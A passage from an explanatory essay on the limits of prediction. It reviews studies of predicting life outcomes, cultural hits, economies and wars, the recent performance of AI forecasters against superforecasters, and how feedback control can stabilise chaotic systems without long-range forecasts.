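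A credible commitment works by removing or penalizing the planner's alternatives. An army that burns the bridge behind it can no longer retreat, so its enemy can predict that it will fight. In matching pennies, by contrast, a player loses by being predictable. Commitments can also calm people who copy one another. A government that guarantees deposits can often stop a bank run, as long as depositors believe it will pay, whereas a forecaster nobody trusts cannot stop one by announcing that the bank is safe.

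## How well can lives and cultural success be predicted from large datasets?

Many predictions about people never reach them, so they cannot react. For example, a teenager usually doesn't know that a researcher has tried to predict her school grades. If the prediction is wrong despite using thousands of facts about her childhood, reflexivity did not cause the error. Social scientists have run several large tests of this kind to find out whether more data and better algorithms would remove the errors.

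### The Fragile Families Challenge

The best-known test used an American survey of children born in large cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. At the child's birth and at ages 1, 3, 5 and 9, interviewers gathered information from parents, teachers and eventually the children, producing 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams used these data to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades and perseverance, the household's material hardship, whether it faced eviction, and whether the main carer lost a job or took part in job training (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*).

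The organisers gave the teams the outcomes for half of the families and scored the predictions on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen, so that a flexible model could not score well by memorising its examples. The score, R², is the skill measure from the first section, calculated with squared errors. Its baseline is the average outcome among the families the teams learned from.

Suppose three children have grades of 2, 3 and 4. Predicting the average of 3 for all of them gives squared errors of 1, 0 and 1, a total of 2. Predictions of 2.5, 3 and 3.5 reduce the total to 0.5, so R² is 1 − 0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions that do worse than predicting the average.

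The best R² scores in the Challenge were about 0.2 for material hardship and school grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Because R² uses squared errors, a score of 0.2 means that the typical error was only about 11% smaller than it would be from guessing the average for every family. A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the winners and beat many other entries. It used the mother's ethnicity, education and marital status at the birth, and a measure of the outcome, or something close to it, from when the child was 9.

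The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were much closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. The predictions also tended to be wrong for the same families, especially those with unusual outcomes, so combining them improved accuracy only slightly.

### Hundreds of outcomes

The six outcomes might have been an unlucky choice. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes at age 15. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome, millions in all. They chose the best model on one set of families and scored it on another, because the best of thousands of models does well partly by luck on the set used to choose it.

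The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. The researchers also compared each chosen model with a regression on a single, automatically selected variable, and the median gain over that regression was 0.01. Even some of the most predictable outcomes needed only one variable.

| Outcome at age 15 | R² of the chosen model | R² with one variable |
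|---|---|---|
| Main carer married to the child's other biological parent | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Child's height | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Child's body mass index | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Household income | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Autism diagnosis | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Height looks like an exception only because the single variable in that case was the child's sex. When the researchers added the child's height percentile at age nine, the two variables together matched the chosen model.

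These results come from half of the families, because Cantrell and colleagues are keeping the other half for a final check after peer review. They used standard methods and left out some newer ones that might do better, such as models already trained on many other tables of data.

### Births in the Netherlands

The American survey covers few families relative to its number of variables, so a much larger dataset might allow better predictions. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. They trained one group of models on a survey of 987 people and the other on government registers covering about four million.

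Only 15% of the people in the registers had a child in those years, so a model that predicted "no child" for everyone would be right 85% of the time. The organisers therefore used a score called F1, which combines precision (the share of people predicted to have a child who did) and recall (the share of new parents whom the model identified).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The best survey model had an F1 score of 0.76 (91% precision, 66% recall), compared with 0.59 for the best register model (55% precision, 64% recall). Part of this gap arose because new parents made up 22% of the survey sample. When the researchers reduced that share to 15%, the survey model's F1 score fell to 0.63. The remaining gap could be due to chance, because the test included only a few hundred people. But when both models made predictions for the same people, the register model's errors were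 still larger.

The survey did so well with so few people mainly because it asked them whether they intended to have a child, and when. A model that used only those answers scored 0.64. The registers record jobs, incomes, homes and relatives, but not intentions. Adding more people to the register data would probably not have closed the gap, since the gains became marginal beyond about 100,000 people. Adding the register model's predictions to the survey model raised its score from 0.63 to 0.68 among people with both kinds of data. So a planner may gain more from a new kind of information than from more of the same kind. The planner would also need honest answers, which people might not give if they distrusted it.

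Sivak and colleagues also estimated the best score any model could achieve. They simulated a population in which having a child depended only on three facts about a person (age, partnership and the wish for a child) and on chance in conception, pregnancy loss and contraceptive failure. Even a model given all three facts scored only 0.86 to 0.94 on a simulated survey, depending on how many births result from contraceptive failure. The real models scored well below this, so there is still room for improvement. The true limit could be lower, because chance also affects jobs, health and relationships, or higher, because better biological data might explain some of what the simulation treats as chance.

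### More favourable results

*Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2023) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. Its model, life2vec, treats a life as a text in which each salary payment, move or diagnosis is a sentence, and finds patterns in it with the type of neural network used in chatbots. The model used day-by-day records of Denmark's six million inhabitants from 2008 to 2015 to predict which people aged 30 to 55 would die in the next four years. It scored 0.41 on a corrected version of the Matthews correlation coefficient, on which 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means guesses unrelated to the outcome. That was 11% better than the alternatives.

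Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, put life2vec's accuracy at about 78%. This figure can't be compared directly with an R² of 0.2, because accuracy depends on how common the outcome is. Predicting that everyone will survive is 99% accurate in a group where 1% die, but only 50% accurate where half die, so 78% could be poor or impressive. Squaring life2vec's correlation of 0.41 gives a rough equivalent of R², about 0.17, which is slightly below the best score for school grades in the Challenge. This conversion understates life2vec's performance because it ignores how confident the model was about each person.

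The tasks also differ, because death often follows an illness recorded in diagnoses, while a bad term at school may come without any recorded warning. In the Dutch contest, a version of life2vec scored 0.57 at predicting births, just below the 0.59 of an established method based on decision trees.

Other studies also report better results for adults or for the near future. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite one that predicted the hourly wages of people in their forties with an R² of 0.53, although total income and employment were still hard to predict. *LifeSentence* (2026) describes a language model that predicts the next event in a person's life and the age at which it happens. The model got both right 35.3% of the time, about three times as often as the closest deep-learning alternative, but it did worse for people in their twenties, when a lot tends to happen. The next event may be only months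 away, while the Challenge required predicting outcomes six years after the last survey.

### Irreducible error and learning error

To find out why the Challenge predictions failed, researchers went back and talked to the families. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, which appeared in a journal in 2024, divide the expected squared error into two parts:

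prediction error = irreducible error + learning error.

Suppose two children give identical answers to every survey question, but one later has a grade average of 2 and the other has a 4. A model has to predict the same number for both. The best prediction is 3, which gives a squared error of 1 for each child, and this is the irreducible error. If the model predicts 2.5 instead, the squared errors are 0.25 and 2.25, which average 1.25. The extra 0.25 is learning error, because a better model could have avoided it.

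Researchers interviewed 40 families, choosing many whose children had done much better or worse than the best model predicted. A boy they call Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 but reported 1.75. That term he had been attending online school from the basement, where he often played video games. His grades recovered after his mother ended the basement lessons. Bella, a happy child from a stable home, began to struggle after her father died. Lola did better than predicted, with help from her grandparents and an elderly neighbour whom the survey had not asked about. The interviews did not reveal a short list of extra survey questions that would have corrected the predictions in general.

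Collecting data on more families reduces learning error but leaves irreducible error unchanged. Asking each family more questions reduces irreducible error, but it can increase learning error because fewer families will resemble each other on every question. Even if each of the 12,942 variables had only two possible values, there would be 2¹²⁹⁴² combinations, far more than the number of atoms in the universe.

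Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to calling any such error irreducible. Part of it comes from ignorance that new measurements could remove, and part may be true randomness. Nobody can measure how much of each remains, because nobody knows what data and methods will exist in future. Lundberg and colleagues agree that different questions would change the irreducible error, so the two groups disagree mainly about what low scores imply. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that the Challenge would reveal a fundamental limit only if the models were close to the best possible and no important information was missing. Neither condition clearly held. They accept the weaker conclusion that predictions from the data usually available will probably be poor, particularly for young and marginalised people.

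Yan and Rahal are right that today's scores do not prove a permanent limit on prediction. But a forecaster also needs the missing information before the event. Medical records might have given some warning of the death of Bella's father, but it is hard to imagine a record from age nine that could have revealed that Charles would spend one term in the basement.

### Hit songs and online cascades

Nobody can rerun Charles's childhood to see whether he ends up in the basement every time, but researchers have done something similar with songs. In the Music Lab experiment, which Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published in 2006, more than 14,000 visitors to a website could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors could not see what anyone else had chosen, and their downloads served as a measure of each song's quality. The researchers randomly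 assigned the others to eight "worlds", where they saw how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

All eight worlds started with the same songs and no downloads, but they produced different hits. "Lockdown" by 52metro ranked 26th among visitors who chose independently, but it came first in one world and 40th in another. The best songs still rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well. When the website listed the songs in order of popularity, which made copying easier, success became more unequal and harder to predict.

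A forecaster could not have predicted which world would make "Lockdown" a hit by measuring the songs better, because the song was the same in every world. But someone who controlled the website could have influenced the result. In a later experiment, Salganik and Watts showed visitors false download counts, and many songs falsely shown as popular became more popular as a result. This influence was limited, because the very best songs tended to recover from a false low ranking.

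In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016), Travis Martin, Jake Hofman and colleagues looked for similar limits on Twitter. They tried to predict the size of cascades, in which people repost a link, their followers repost it again, and so on. Even with a huge amount of data on the users, the content and the success of earlier posts, their best models explained less than half of the variance in cascade size. They then simulated cascades on an artificial network. Accurate prediction was possible if all posts were equally appealing and the forecaster knew exactly how appealing they were. Small differences in appeal between posts, or small errors in estimating it, considerably reduced the best achievable accuracy.

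### Why averages are often easier

A forecaster who cannot say which people will have a child may still be able to say how many will. Suppose each of 10,000 people has a 15% chance of having a child within three years, and each person's outcome is independent of the others. The expected number of new parents is 1,500, and the typical deviation from it is

√(10,000 × 0.15 × 0.85) ≈ 36,

or about 2%. The surprises in individual lives largely cancel out. For the same reason, Lundberg and colleagues note that researchers can estimate the average outcome of a group well even when its members differ widely. Cantrell and colleagues found a small effect of this kind within single families. Scales that combine several survey answers had a median R² of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for other outcomes.

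Surprises cancel out only if they are mostly independent. A recession, for example, could lead many couples to postpone having children at the same time. A correlation of just 0.01 between any two people's outcomes raises the typical deviation in the example from 36 to about 360. Adding more people then hardly reduces the percentage error, because the same surprise affects them all.

Copying has a similar effect. A song's download count combines thousands of choices, but in the Music Lab each download could influence the next visitor, so early chance differences grew instead of cancelling out. A forecaster could still have predicted that visible download counts would make a few songs much more popular than the rest, but not which songs.

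## How far ahead can economies, wars and politics be forecast?

Economies and wars depend on people who react to one another, so unexpected events in individual lives do not always cancel out. Researchers test how much of the outcome forecasters can still predict by asking them for probabilities and scoring the answers once the result is known.

### Scoring a probability

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. An analyst who gives a ceasefire a 70% chance of lasting until June scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it lasts and 0.7² = 0.49 if it collapses. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

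The score rewards honesty. If 70% is the right probability, the analyst's score will average

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

If she exaggerates and says 90%, her score will average 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is no better than always answering 50%.

A low Brier score does not always show skill. If one ceasefire in ten lasts, someone who knows only that rate and gives every ceasefire a 10% chance of lasting will average 0.09. A forecaster has to score lower than that to show skill.

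### Experts and superforecasters

Between 1984 and 2003, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts, including officials, professors and journalists. He asked, for example, whether a country's economic growth would speed up, or whether a governing party would keep its majority. Most of the forecasts he analysed in his 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, looked one to five years ahead. Experts forecasting in their own fields did little better than experts from other fields, and they struggled to beat a forecast based on how often such events had happened before.

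Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, point out that the experts in the book did better than random guessing, and that the book had no data that could settle how well forecasting works beyond five years. Many people had taken it to show that experts do no better than chance and that forecasting further ahead than that is futile. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, notes that accuracy fell less between the short-term and longer-term forecasts than he had expected from other people's descriptions of the results.

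Tetlock then helped lead the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Each year the project put roughly the best 2% of its volunteers in their own teams and called them superforecasters. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 paper by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen as reliably as ordinary volunteers looking 60 days ahead.

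Muehlhauser describes an unpublished project report on forecasting skill at different lead times. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary volunteers did roughly as well as chance. Superforecasters did much better than chance, and about as well as they did 125 days before the close. On these questions, the forecast horizon was about a year for ordinary volunteers and longer, by an unknown amount, for superforecasters. But most of the project's questions covered only one to six months, so the year-ahead results come from a minority of them.

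Superforecasters may have less of an advantage over specialists. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about long-term risks such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-range questions had resolved, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

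### Forecasts of ten years or more

Muehlhauser tried to find out how accurate forecasts looking at least ten years ahead had been, and concluded that he could learn very little from the historical record. Many of the forecasts were too vague to score. In 1964, for example, forecasters predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Few forecasters gave probabilities, and he could rarely compare their forecasts with a simple baseline.

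Some old forecasts were precise. One from 1980 put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the true figure was about 6.1 billion. Population changes slowly, because most of the people who will be alive in 20 years have already been born. But extending the existing trend might have worked as well. Muehlhauser points out that both sides of the debate can pick examples that suit them.

The best evidence comes from answers to a few questions that Tetlock asked in 1988 and 1997 and could finally score in 2022. He asked how likely various countries were to declare that they had nuclear weapons, or to change their borders, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues chose these subjects because change was uncommon but frequent enough to test, affecting between 5% and 25% of cases over 25 years. Naming the American president 25 years ahead would have been too much to expect of anyone,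 and it was already obvious that Pakistan was more likely than Iceland to acquire nuclear weapons.

A forecaster can do well on such questions without having any idea when the event will happen. If the chance of an event is f in each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is

1 − (1 − f)^T.

A country with a 2% chance each year of testing a nuclear bomb has about a 10% chance of doing so within five years and a 40% chance within 25. Structural engineers similarly estimate how quickly the risk of a house sliding down a hill rises, even though they can't predict the date.

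Specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists did, but they predicted border changes no better. Accuracy on borders also fell faster with time. Unlike knowledge about separatist movements, knowledge about reactors and governments' motives therefore seems to have stayed useful for decades.

This result is weak support for long-range forecasting in general. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge small samples, crude measures of expertise and forecasters who had little time to think. They also recalculated the scores for alternative histories, and found that the specialists' lead would have grown if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022 and vanished if there had been a nuclear war. So the result depends partly on a few events that might easily have turned out otherwise.

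### Recessions and market prices

Economic forecasters can check their forecasts often, because statistical offices publish new figures every month or quarter. In *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (2018), Zidong An, João Tovar Jalles and Prakash Loungani examined 153 recessions in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. In April of the year before each recession, the average private-sector forecast predicted a recession in only five of the 153 cases. Forecasters usually noticed that the economy was weakening, but underestimated the fall in output until the recession year was almost over.

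This test is rather harsh, because an average can conceal the risk of a recession that the forecaster did foresee. Suppose an economist thinks there is a 30% chance that output will shrink by 2% and a 70% chance that it will grow by 3%. Her average forecast is growth of 1.5%, so if the recession comes, she appears to have missed it. A broader test compares forecasts with the historical average. Jörg Breitung and Malte Knüppel did this in *How far can we forecast?* (2021) for the main figures that professional economists predict, such as growth and inflation. They found that the forecasts contained hardly any information beyond two to four quarters ahead.

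The horizon for share prices is shorter still, as one would expect if traders quickly exploit any pattern they find. In the M6 competition of 2022–23, organised by the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis and colleagues, 163 teams looked at 100 shares and funds every four weeks. They estimated the probability that each would rank in the top fifth by returns over the next four weeks, in the second fifth, and so on. Fewer than a quarter of the teams beat a baseline that gave every fifth a probability of 20%, and the winner's error was only about 2% lower than the baseline's.

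### Wars and social change

Researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo run the ViEWS project, which forecasts monthly deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead. In 2020 they invited other teams to predict how the number of deaths would change across Africa over the six months from October. One baseline was a forecast of no change, which is hard to beat because most peaceful places stay peaceful and most wars continue.

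A model can beat that baseline without foreseeing any new war. If calmer months tend to follow unusually violent ones, the model only has to predict a partial return to normal. A combination of the entries predicted better than the average entry, which was the clearest lesson of the competition. In a second competition, ViEWS asked for the probabilities of a full range of possible death tolls, since a small chance of catastrophic escalation can matter more to a government than the most likely figure.

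The economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh call predicting the outbreak of war in a previously peaceful country the "hard problem" of conflict forecasting. Recent violence is a strong predictor of future violence, so models do well in countries with recent violence and much worse in those without it. Mueller and Rauh found that the topics of millions of newspaper articles gave some warning of these outbreaks, but war is so unlikely in any one peaceful country that most alarms are still false.

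Social scientists have also tried to forecast changes in attitudes and moods. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023), by Igor Grossmann and many colleagues, reports two forecasting tournaments. Teams received past data and made monthly predictions, covering up to a year, of measures such as political polarisation, life satisfaction and racial bias in the United States. On average they did no better than simple statistical methods, such as taking the historical mean or assuming no change, or than the combined guesses of 802 members of the public. Teams did better if they knew the subject, used simple models and relied on past data.

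### AI forecasters

Until 2025 the best human forecasters clearly outperformed AI systems. Current systems are built on the language models behind chatbots. They search for news and data, reason through a question and often combine the answers of several models.

One of the main tests is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Its dataset questions come automatically from sources such as economic statistics and share prices, and its market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. In October 2025 superforecasters led with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081, according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025). The best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

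By July 2026 the gap between AI systems and superforecasters had largely disappeared. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports no statistically significant difference in accuracy between superforecasters and systems from the start-up Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above superforecasters on market questions, which more often require judgement about unusual events.

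The comparison is indirect because the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different ones, so the result depends on the adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that developers now know what the dataset questions look like and can prepare for them. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the Forecasting Research Institute also warns that its own comparison becomes less reliable with time, and plans a new round with superforecasters.

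Another weakness of the market questions is that a system can score well by copying the market price. *The copier line*, a pseudonymous analysis from August 2026, finds that none of 527 forecasters reliably beat the price supplied with the question. The superforecasters' market score comes from only 57 resolved questions, but it counts as much toward their overall result as their score on 521 dataset questions.

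The forecasting platform Metaculus makes a more direct comparison. Its professional forecasters and the best AI systems, which it calls bots, answer the same questions. If an event happens, the bots' score against the professionals is

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability).

A score of −20 means that the bots gave the event about 82% of the probability the professionals gave it. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the average score for each season in which both took part.

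| Season | Bots' average score against professionals | Professionals significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots caught up sooner than Metaculus expected. In February 2026 Metaculus (2026) projected that they could pass the professionals by the middle of 2027. However, the table compares teams. Four of the ten professionals still outperformed every individual bot in summer 2026, down from nine in spring.

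On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, in a contest open to people and bots. Other AI systems came second and fifth. One developer in Texas built the winner, and he told reporters he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head tests.

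Some developers also point to profits on prediction markets. One reportedly turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in the market's history. But among so many traders, a few will do extraordinarily well partly by luck.

### Short questions and leaked answers

Nearly all of this evidence concerns forecasts a few months ahead. Questions in Metaculus's spring tournament resolved between January and May 2026, and a typical one asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The Metaculus Cup covers four months. A system joins the main ForecastBench ranking 50 days after submission, so its first score can come only from questions that resolved within those 50 days. Good Judgment notes that the resolved questions in general lean towards the shortest lead times.

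The lead times are short because the organisers want to prevent cheating. Researchers could get immediate results by asking an AI system about past events, but its training data may include the outcomes, or it may find them on a web page updated later. ForecastBench and Metaculus avoid this by asking only about future events. Metaculus also hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots to prevent copying. These precautions work well, but asking only about future events means that a ten-year forecast takes ten years to score.

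AI systems will answer longer-range questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking one whether the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. After five minutes it put the chance at 7%, explaining that there are more than 200 cold viruses and that 50 years of work on vaccines had failed. The explanation sounds sensible, but nobody will know for many years whether such forecasts are accurate.

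To choose between two policies, a planner has to predict what would happen under each, including the one it rejects, and the tournaments rarely test this kind of forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found in about 2025 that AI systems did significantly worse on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" Even a correct answer to such a question can mislead a planner. If a bad economy makes voters elect the opposition, a forecaster may rightly expect a bad economy after an opposition victory, although the victory did not cause it. Researchers at the institute are studying this problem with a computer strategy game, in which they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

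### Accuracy and the horizon

The Metaculus tournaments include a fairly clean test of whether more reasoning improves a forecast. In spring 2026, Metaculus entered each of eight language models twice, once with a standard amount of reasoning and once with more. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that all eight models did better with more reasoning. GPT-5.1's average score, for example, rose from 4.6 to 11.3. The eight results are not fully independent, because all the pairs answered the same questions, but they are good evidence that forecasts a few months ahead can still be improved.

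AI systems now reason better, and they also read far more than people can. For one question, a bot worked through election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents. It can do in half an hour what would take a skilled forecaster a week. Part of the recent gain therefore comes from cheap labour and better information, which a team of people could also supply at greater cost.

It is less clear that intelligence has extended how far ahead people can forecast. Better forecasters usually keep some skill for longer, as superforecasters did on questions a year ahead. But even the best forecaster will miss a recession that begins with a shock that left no trace in any data the year before. In such cases, better forecasts at three months do not lead to better forecasts at twelve. There are not yet enough results at long lead times to tell whether AI systems are extending the horizon or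 only improving short-range forecasts.

The methods that win short contests may also work less well over longer periods. Metaculus instructs its own bots to put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That is better advice for a question about next month than for one about a decade in which something important changes. Both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI.

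AI systems have so far matched the best human forecasters but not clearly surpassed them, which is still consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans. The bots' improvement between spring and summer 2026 was too small to be statistically significant. They may be close to a limit that people had already almost reached, or they may go on to surpass people, as chess programs did. Results from a few more seasons should show which, at least for questions about the next few months. For longer-range questions, researchers would like to remove everything an AI system knows about recent decades and then ask it to forecast them. This would avoid the wait for outcomes, provided researchers could be sure that the system had no remaining information about what happened.

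## Can feedback control take the place of long-range prediction?

Someone balancing a broomstick on her palm cannot predict which way it will lean ten seconds from now. If she closed her eyes and followed a planned sequence of hand movements, which is open-loop control, the stick would soon fall because she could not correct for the first unexpected wobble. With her eyes open, she can see the stick start to lean, move her hand under it and look again. This is feedback control, which requires her to predict only the next fraction of a second.

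A simple model shows why it works. Let x be the system's distance from where the controller wants it, and u the controller's push. At each step,

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t).

If a is greater than 1, the system is unstable, and without any pushes an error grows in proportion to a^t. With a = 1.5, an error of one millimetre becomes 3.3 metres after 20 steps. A planner who measured x only once could choose pushes to cancel the measured error, but any error in that measurement would still grow at the same rate. A controller that measures x at every step can push by −1.5 times the measured value. If each measurement is wrong by at most a millimetre, the system is never more than 1.5 millimetres off target after a push, however long it runs.

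### How much a controller has to observe

The measurements can be very crude. In *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) studied this model with a random disturbance and a controller that receives one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question, at each step. Suppose a is 1.5, the disturbance is never larger than 1, and x is between −4 and 4. The controller learns only which side of the target the system is on, and pushes it by 3 towards the other side. If x was between 0 and 4, it grows to between 0 and 6, and the push brings it to between −3 and 3. The disturbance can then take it no further than −4 or 4, so the controller can repeat this forever.

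There is a minimum, however. At each step, the range of places where the system might be stretches by a factor of a. One bit of observation can at best halve that range, and R bits can divide it by 2^R. The data-rate theorem therefore says that a controller needs more than

log₂|a|

bits per step. If errors grow fivefold per step, it needs more than log₂5, or about 2.32 bits. Kostina and her colleagues prove that a controller choosing from the same list of messages every time needs six messages in this case, and that six are enough. In a system with several variables, the requirements for all the growing errors add up, as *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) explains. Errors that shrink by themselves add nothing.

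In Heninger's pinball, errors grow about fivefold per bounce. To predict twelve bounces at launch, a forecaster has to locate the ball to within the width of an atom, which takes about 28 bits of information. By the theorem, a controller needs about the same amount over twelve bounces, but it can collect 2.32 bits per bounce. Each measurement only has to locate the ball to within a few millimetres, and the controller can continue for thousands of bounces. But it would also need a way to push the ball between the disks, which an ordinary player does not have.

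Large shocks are harder to handle. To deal with them, Kostina and her colleagues' controller occasionally checks whether the system is still within the expected range. If it is not, the controller stops applying corrections and searches larger and larger ranges until it finds the system. *Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain* (2018) shows that a controller with limited observations can also stabilise a system whose growth rate changes unpredictably.

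These proofs assume the controller can apply unlimited force, but real controllers can't. If a is 1.5 and the strongest push is 3, then once x exceeds 6, the controller can never bring the system back, even with better observation, because each step adds more than 3 to the error.

### Small pushes in chaotic systems

In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how to control chaos with very little force. A chaotic system never settles into a repeating cycle, but it usually passes close to many cycles that it could follow if nothing disturbed it. Their method is to wait until the system comes near one of these cycles and then make small adjustments to keep it there.

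Lorenz's doubling rule is a simple example. The number 2/3 stays at 2/3 under this rule, since 2 − 4/3 = 2/3, but any small error doubles at each step. Suppose a controller must hold the number at 2/3 and can change it by at most 0.02 per step. It waits until the number comes within 0.01 of 2/3, which happens about once in 50 steps on average. The next step doubles the error to at most 0.02, and the controller cancels it. With pushes a tenth as strong, it would have to wait about 500 steps. The controller can thus make up for weaker pushes by waiting longer, if it has the time.

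William Ditto, Steven Rauseo and Mark Spano demonstrated the method in a laboratory the same year. They used an upright metal ribbon whose stiffness depended on the magnetic field around it. In a varying field, the ribbon bent back and forth chaotically. By slightly adjusting the field, they made the ribbon repeat its motion every cycle or every second cycle, and could switch between the two. They had no equations for the ribbon and worked out the adjustments from measurements of its earlier motion.

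Spaceflight engineers also use this sensitivity. In 1982 NASA began redirecting ISEE-3, a spacecraft that had been studying the solar wind, towards a comet. It had far too little fuel to go there directly, so engineers used small engine burns to send it past the Moon five times, and it flew through the comet's tail in 1985. They could do this because they knew the laws of motion and the spacecraft's position very accurately, so their forecasts stayed reliable for much longer than the time between burns.

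### Pinball players and vibrating pendulums

Heninger's description of expert pinball players suggests that a strategy can work consistently without long-range prediction, although he wrote that someone who cannot predict what will happen cannot plan such a strategy. A player who catches the ball on a flipper removes nearly all the accumulated error and then has to predict only the next shot. If she usually gets the ball back, the limit of twelve bounces hardly affects her score. She still has little influence over a ball among the disks, so experts try to keep it away from them.

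Critics of the chaos argument also cite a pendulum that stands upside down when its pivot vibrates rapidly up and down. If the pendulum leans slightly, the vibration on average pulls it back towards the vertical. For a weight on a light rod, this works when

(A·ω)² > 2·g·L,

where A is how far the pivot moves to either side of its middle position, ω is 2π times the number of vibrations per second, g is the acceleration due to gravity and L is the length of the rod. A 10-centimetre pendulum whose pivot moves one centimetre each way needs about 22 vibrations per second. A similar method can hold up a double pendulum, which normally swings chaotically.

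This is good evidence that chaotic systems need not stay unpredictable, but it does not involve feedback. The motor vibrates the pivot in the same way whatever the pendulum does, so the controller needs no observations. The vibration makes the upright position stable, so small errors shrink instead of growing. Engineers can do this because they control the pivot and the pendulum has only a few ways to move. A planner would have to find a comparable change for an economy or a political system.

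### Attempts to steer the weather

If small disturbances can grow into storms, a small push at the right place and time might turn a storm away from a city. From 1962 to 1981, the US government's Project Stormfury tried to weaken hurricanes by dropping silver iodide into their clouds, without clear success. Most researchers now test such ideas in simulations.

Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, tried to prevent the irregular reversals of circulation in Lorenz's three-equation model. Their controller received only measurements with random errors, every eight time steps, and used them to update three slightly different forecasts. If any forecast showed a reversal, the controller compared it with one that did not and calculated a series of small pushes from the difference. Pushes less than a twentieth the size of a typical measurement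 error prevented every reversal in 39 of 40 runs, but pushes ten times as large did so in only 21.

Feedback control still required forecasts. The successful runs used forecasts of about four swings of the circulation, and control rarely worked with forecasts shorter than 2.5 swings. A reversal took about 2.3 swings to develop, and small pushes had to begin early. *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) reports an improved method that works with smaller pushes and shorter forecasts.

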